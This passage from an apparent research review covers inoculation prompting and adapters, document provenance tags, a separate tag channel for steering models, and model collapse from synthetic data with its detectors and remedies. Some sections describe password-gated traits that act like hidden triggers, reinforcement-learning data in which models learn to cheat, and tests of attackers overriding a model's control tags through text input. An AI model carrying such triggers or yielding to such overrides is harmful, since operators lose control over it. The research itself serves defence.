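Clean examples under the inoculation prompt can even be useful. When the researchers replaced up to half of the bad answers under that prompt with clean ones, the trait became weaker when requested, roughly in proportion to the share replaced. This is expected if the model matches the frequencies in its training data, which also means that the trait does not disappear.

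Another extension makes the trait depend on a password. Bad examples carry the inoculation prompt with the correct password, and some clean examples carry it with a wrong one. The trait was then much weaker when the password was missing, wrong or slightly altered. A company could delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model. The researchers did not automatically search for other prompts that might bring out the trait.

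### Inoculation with removable weights

An instruction can inoculate only against behaviour that it can describe, and it works best when the model can and will produce that behaviour on request. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They trained one adapter on separate data that showed only the undesired trait, then froze it and trained a second adapter on the mixed data with the first still attached. Because the first adapter already supplied the undesired trait, training put less pressure on the second to learn it. For deployment, they discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

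One test used a cipher that the model could not produce on request. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward by 7 places, the second by 8, the third by 9 and so on, so the French "oui" becomes "vcr". The model trained only on French text in this cipher. With an inoculation adapter, it learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting did not prevent it from learning the cipher. The adapters also suppressed hate speech, which the original model refused to write when asked, while prompting failed to do so.

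The researchers compared three versions of the adapter with four other methods in nine experiments. The simplest version suppressed undesired traits strongly but kept less of the desired ones than inoculation prompting. The other two, which use learned controls called gates to adjust the strength of the adapters, kept more of the desired traits but suppressed the undesired ones less. On average, the adapters offered the best available trade-offs, but the uncertainty was too large to establish how much better they were.

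The simplest version also left far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, perhaps because training does not tie the trait to particular words. The version that kept most of the desired traits left substantially more triggers than the simplest one. All three versions require separate examples of the undesired trait, which may be harder to get than a one-sentence instruction.

### A context for every training document

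*Inoculate Everything*, a 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, would extend inoculation to all of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Each document would start with a description of its source and reliability, such as a statement that its quality is unknown. In reinforcement learning, the description could include a warning that the scoring may be faulty or that a particular answer is known to involve cheating. A special separator token would follow the description. Only the company running the model could insert this token, so users could not fake the trusted part of the prompt.

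The proposal has no experiments behind it, and its author raises several objections:

- The model would still learn how to cheat, and the description does not tell it when to avoid cheating. It would probably need further training for that.
- If most examples in some setting show bad behaviour, the model may associate the behaviour with the setting and ignore the description.
- If every description is the same, the model may memorise the words without applying them to the text that follows.
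- A model that changes its behaviour so readily in response to a description could be dangerous if someone supplied the wrong one.

The second objection already has some support, since the Python format in the insecure-code experiments brought out bad behaviour without any description of the data. In the metadata experiments, a model that saw a web address before every training document did badly without one, so a model trained entirely with descriptions might also depend on them. The author's plan partly avoids this problem, because the company would also supply a description whenever someone used the model.

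*Don't Inoculate Everything* appeared a few days after the original proposal, and its author thinks the two conflict less than their titles suggest. A description could include confident labels for clean examples, so the author regards the stratified method as a richer form of inoculation. Both approaches tell the model which examples to trust, but the stratified method uses those examples to teach a default that should hold under any ordinary prompt, whereas the original proposal relies on a suitable description being present.

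### A control channel separate from the text

Tags and instructions usually appear in the same input as the rest of the text, so a user can type something that imitates or contradicts them. To prevent this, Castillo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that receives its tags through a separate part of the network. An encoder reads the tags, and a decoder reads and writes the text. The decoder can use the encoder's output, but no information flows back, so the text cannot change how the encoder represents the tags.

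The tags describe the content of each stretch of about 256 tokens. The researchers produced them automatically by running the training text through another language model and recording which interpretable features were active inside it. They filtered 65,536 features for quality and grouped similar ones, which left 844 tags. A tag can mark a feature as present or absent, so an operator can steer the model away from a feature as well as towards it. The researchers also spliced together pieces of different texts during training, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and the tags more useful.

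They then tested whether an attacker who controlled the text input could override the tags. Their model resisted these attacks better than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model of similar size, and responded to steering about as well, despite being trained on less than 5% as many tokens. A 400-million-parameter version also beat a model of the same size trained with the same recipe but without the separate channel. That comparison is better evidence for the design, because the two larger models also differed in their training data.

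The separation is incomplete in ordinary use. When the model predicts its own tags, it uses the text it has read so far, so that text indirectly influences the channel. The decoder also reads the user's words directly. An operator who wants to suppress a behaviour therefore has to set the relevant tags, which is possible only if the behaviour is among the features the 844 tags describe.

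## Data whose origin has to be guessed

Developers who generate synthetic text know which examples to tag or train on first, but web text usually isn't labeled as synthetic or natural. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI has generated or edited text on about a quarter of crawlable pages. Developers have to guess which pages those are, and any mistakes carry over into the tags or the training order. Much of the research on this problem comes from concern about model collapse.

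### Repeated training on model output

Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of natural text. Even a perfect model will leave it out of a 1,000-word sample 37% of the time, and a new model trained only on that sample cannot learn it. Each further round loses more rare material, which later rounds can't recover. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple statistical version of this process. In that version, a model given no natural data after the first round ends up producing a single token.

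In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran such a loop with two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia passages and had it rewrite the second half of every passage. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the results, and repeated this for nine rounds. The table gives perplexity on human-written Wikipedia text.

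| How the model chose each token | GPT-2, start | GPT-2, end | SmolLM2, start | SmolLM2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely | 29.3 | 82.7 | 13.4 | 90.2 |
| Sampling from the 50 most likely | 29.3 | 48.4 | 13.4 | 19.0 |
| Sampling, slightly favouring likely tokens | 29.2 | 44.6 | 13.4 | 23.7 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 29.3 | 58.6 | 13.4 | 14.8 |

Every model got worse, but the increase ranged from about 10% to nearly sevenfold. The best-known earlier experiments, by Shumailov and colleagues, used beam search, which was among the most damaging methods here. Developers rarely use beam search for open-ended writing.

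### Keeping the natural data

These loops also replace the natural continuations after the first round, which developers have little reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the old data with adding to it. The researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, generated an equally large set of new stories from each model, and trained the next model from scratch. The loss rose with every round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when all the earlier stories were kept. Replacing the stories with a larger synthetic set each time slowed the rise but did not stop it.

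They also proved that in linear regression, if the first model's error is 1, replacing the data raises it to 10 after ten rounds. With accumulation, round i adds at most 1/i², so the error is at most about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, strengthens this kind of result for two simple models, proving that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the developer retains them.

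Accumulation doesn't require labels; the developer only has to keep the old data set. Dey and Donoho (2024) point out in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that each model trains on the whole pool without distinguishing real from synthetic data.

Synthetic data can harm a model even when the error is bounded. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating too much of it can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. In the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces slowly got worse and stopped generating details such as glasses. The "real" stories in their language experiments were themselves synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a safe ratio of real to synthetic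 data.

### The theorem about small shares

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, proved a more pessimistic result. They studied linear regression on n examples with d coefficients, where a share p of the examples is synthetic and follows slightly wrong coefficients. For large n, the error on natural data is approximately

σ²·d/n + p²·c²

where σ² is the noise in the data and c² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the natural. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so any fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops improvement. The earlier regression example follows the same rule. With 80% synthetic data and a bias of 3, the intercept was wrong by 2.4, and 2.4² equals 0.8² × 3².

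"Collapse" here means that progress stops, which is much milder than a model repeating one word. The error at which it stops can also be very low. With σ² = c² = 1 and 100 coefficients, a synthetic share of 1% adds 0.0001 to the error, and the noise term falls to that level only at a million examples. With a share of 50%, the two terms are equal at 400 examples.

The theorem assumes that the share and quality of the synthetic data stay fixed as the data set grows, and that the model cannot tell the sources apart. Dohmatob and colleagues also considered a developer who knows the source labels and gives each source its own weight in the loss. The best weight for the synthetic data then tends to zero as the data grow. They did not analyse a model that receives the source label as an input, as it would with a tag. A tag that acts as a constant shift would not remove the second term, because the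 theorem's mismatch affects every coefficient, so removing the term would require a more flexible tag.

The language model evidence is weaker than the theorem. Synthetic data slowed improvement in small models trained on children's stories. The researchers expected a plateau but did not show one. Kang and colleagues found that one round of training on rewritten web pages mixed with natural text sped up learning, which they argue limits how far the theory extends to real pretraining.

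### A worked example of imperfect detection

Suppose half of a corpus of 1,000 documents is synthetic, and a detector tags 90% of the synthetic documents as synthetic but also wrongly tags 5% of the natural ones. It tags 450 synthetic and 25 natural documents, and leaves 50 synthetic and 475 natural ones untagged. About 5.3% of the tagged documents are therefore natural, and about 9.5% of the untagged documents are synthetic.

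The same detector gives very different pools when the synthetic share changes.

| Synthetic share of corpus | Synthetic text in untagged pool | Natural text in tagged pool |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 51.4% |
| 25% | 3.4% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 29.6% | 1.4% |

When 5% of the documents are synthetic, more than half of those tagged as synthetic are natural, so the tag is a poor guide to origin. When 80% are synthetic, the tag is accurate, but a large fraction of the untagged documents are also synthetic.

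In the earlier example, synthetic text answers a question with A 70% of the time and natural text does so 20% of the time. A model trained without tags on the half-synthetic corpus learns a probability of 0.45 for A. With the detector's tags, the model learns a probability of about 0.25 for A when the tag is absent. The tags remove four fifths of the distortion, and the rest is leakage that more training on these labels will not remove.

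When the data is ordered, the untagged pool goes last. In the earlier single-weight example, where synthetic data favours 1 and natural data favours 0, the weight would settle near 0.095 after a long last stage. The 25 natural documents in the first stage still contribute, but later training may partly overwrite what the model learned from them.

Missed synthetic documents do more damage than wrongly flagged natural ones in both cases, as Dymkiewicz and colleagues found with mislabelled examples in their stratified method. A stricter detector might catch 99% of synthetic text but wrongly flag 20% of natural text. The untagged pool would then be only 1.2% synthetic. Losing that natural text matters most for an ordering, because it shrinks the last stage and makes it easier to overfit.

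The calculation assumes that errors are random, but detectors are more likely to miss synthetic text that reads like human writing and to flag human text that is formulaic. The tag would then partly mean "formulaic prose", and the model might learn to avoid plain legal or technical language when the tag is absent. A detector's tag also contains no information beyond what is in the document. It can still help the model predict the opening, because the detector has already read the text that follows the tag.

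### How well current detectors work

Drayson and colleagues trained a detector on text from ten subject areas and 27 language models. It was 94.8% accurate on similar text but 86.1% accurate on new subject areas and text from GPT-4, which was not among those 27. Developers face conditions like those in the second test, because new models keep appearing.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, September 2026) aims to judge a whole corpus before training, without any examples labelled as synthetic. It combines three measurements: the variety of words, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then calculates how far the corpus is from a sample of older, human-written text.

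On text from model families held out of the scoring, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96. AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a random generated document as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. With a target of 5% false alarms, the actual rate was 4.4% to 6.7%, depending on the type of text. A simpler way to set the threshold had produced rates of up to 21%.

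These figures come from tiny tests. Each AUROC was computed from 12 clean documents and 12 generated by small models, and results varied by 0.05 to 0.15 between repeated runs. The false-alarm test used templates for every type of text except code, and it replaced the three language models with a measurement that takes less compute. The two sets of figures therefore do not describe a single working detector, and neither gives the share of synthetic text caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. Computing time is a further obstacle, because the three models needed roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens on ordinary processors without batching.

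Identifying which model wrote a text is harder than detecting that the text is synthetic. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of seven models had written a summary of financial risks. Its accuracy was 98.7% on the original text, 53.1% after another model paraphrased it and 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Distinguishing generated from human text remained nearly perfect throughout. However, the human examples were extracts from filings and the generated ones were summaries, so the detector may have been telling extracts from summaries. For web text that people have edited or rephrased, a single tag for all synthetic text is more realistic than one for each generator.

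Watermarks could replace some of this guesswork. To watermark its text, a model uses certain words slightly more often, which leaves a statistical pattern that a program can check for later. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists proposals to use watermarks to filter synthetic data out of training sets, and the same pattern could supply a provenance tag. But the method works only if the companies that run the models add watermarks, and *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that watermarks are not widely adopted.

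### Using a detector's score in training

Drayson and colleagues used their detector to change how often each text appeared in training. They drew each text with a weight proportional to (1 − q)ᵇ, where q is the estimated probability that the text is synthetic and b is at least 1. With b = 2, a text with q = 0.1 is 81 times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.9. This avoids having to either keep or discard doubtful texts outright.

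Another experiment repeated the nine-round loop with natural text in every round and the labels hidden from the reweighting method. Compared with training on the whole pool, reweighting lowered the final perplexity in all 12 settings, by 1.5% to 7.4% in 11 of them and by 26% in the other. When the pool was half natural, reweighting also did better than training on the natural half alone, so the remaining synthetic text appeared to be useful.

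That comparison favours reweighting. The researchers drew 1.5 times as many examples as the pool contained, so the reweighted model trained on about three times as many examples as the model trained only on natural text. Some of the reweighted model's advantage may come from the longer training.

Armstrong tested whether information about origin helps in choosing among synthetic examples. In each of three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote 160 texts, and Armstrong retrained it on 80 of them. One rule kept the texts that were hardest for the classifier to assign to a single source, and another kept those that were most predictable to a separate language model. Perplexity on human text rose by 7.37 points per round under the origin rule, 7.54 under the predictability rule and 7.39 with random selection. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so a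 smaller benefit is possible. All the candidates were synthetic, so the experiment did not test whether information about origin helps separate natural text from synthetic.

No published study appears to have tested provenance tags against model collapse. The evidence for using them is indirect, such as the experiments in which a token helped a model store facts amid junk data. The closest result is from Caswell and colleagues, whose tagged system gained slightly from a second round of back-translation, but one extra round is a weak test of a problem that builds up over many rounds. A direct test could repeat the accumulation experiment with a tag on every generated story, and omit the tag when generating the next set. None of the collapse experiments described here put natural data last in training, either.

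### Ignoring confident predictions

Shabgahi and colleagues avoid labels by changing the loss. They observed that a model gives higher probabilities to text it has generated than to unseen text. Their method ignores any token the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. A token predicted at 0.95 would normally add 0.05 to the loss, but with this method it adds nothing. Training then concentrates on less predictable tokens, which should help preserve rare material.

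The experiments tested this on two models with about 1 billion parameters. Each round regenerated all the earlier data and added a new batch of natural text. The table gives the average score for the Wikipedia data on three tests of grammar, common sense and factual recall.

| Model and loss | Natural data only | After five synthetic rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary loss | 65.9 | 59.4 |
| Llama, confident tokens ignored | 67.8 | 61.1 |
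| Gemma, ordinary loss | 67.6 | 60.6 |
| Gemma, confident tokens ignored | 68.9 | 61.5 |

The new loss gave better scores in every case, but its advantage was no larger after the synthetic rounds than before them. On these tests, it seems to have improved training in general without slowing the decline. The stronger claim is about factual recall, tested on the portion of the data that the model regenerated every round. With the new loss, accuracy took 2.3 times as long to fall below 75% according to the abstract, but 1.7 times as long according to the conclusion.

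The signal may also be weaker on the real web, where text comes from many models. In the researchers' comparison, the original Llama model was no more confident on text generated by its fine-tuned version than on other text. The method also ignores predictable tokens in natural text because it cannot distinguish them from those in generated text.

### Checking examples instead of their origin

A verifier, which may be a person, a stronger model or a program, judges whether an example is good enough to use, regardless of who or what wrote it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates examples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model retrains on the accepted examples.

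For linear regression, they proved that verification can improve the model at first because it removes examples with large random errors. With enough accepted examples, repeated rounds then pull the model towards the verifier's estimate. Suppose the correct value of a weight is 0, the model starts at −0.2, the verifier's estimate is centred on 0.3, and each round halves the model's distance from 0.3. The weight moves to 0.05, then 0.175, then 0.24. The error falls from 0.2 to 0.05 in the first round, but by the third round it is larger than at the start.

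Yi and colleagues trained an image model on only 500 real images of handwritten digits and used a verifier to keep the best 10% of its output in each round. After 40 rounds, the model scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A model trained on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6. The best verifier had been trained on those 60,000 images, so its selections carried information that the image model lacked. Verifiers trained on fewer images brought smaller gains, and the weakest sometimes made the model worse.

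They also had a small language model summarise news articles, and kept the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while training without selection brought no clear change. The selection relied on the human-written summaries, which a developer with unlabelled web text would not have.

Verification is most promising where a reliable check exists, such as running a program against tests. It also catches errors in human-written code that a provenance tag would not mark. For essays or news, the verifier is usually another model, and repeated selection could gradually replace the variety of natural writing with that model's preferences.
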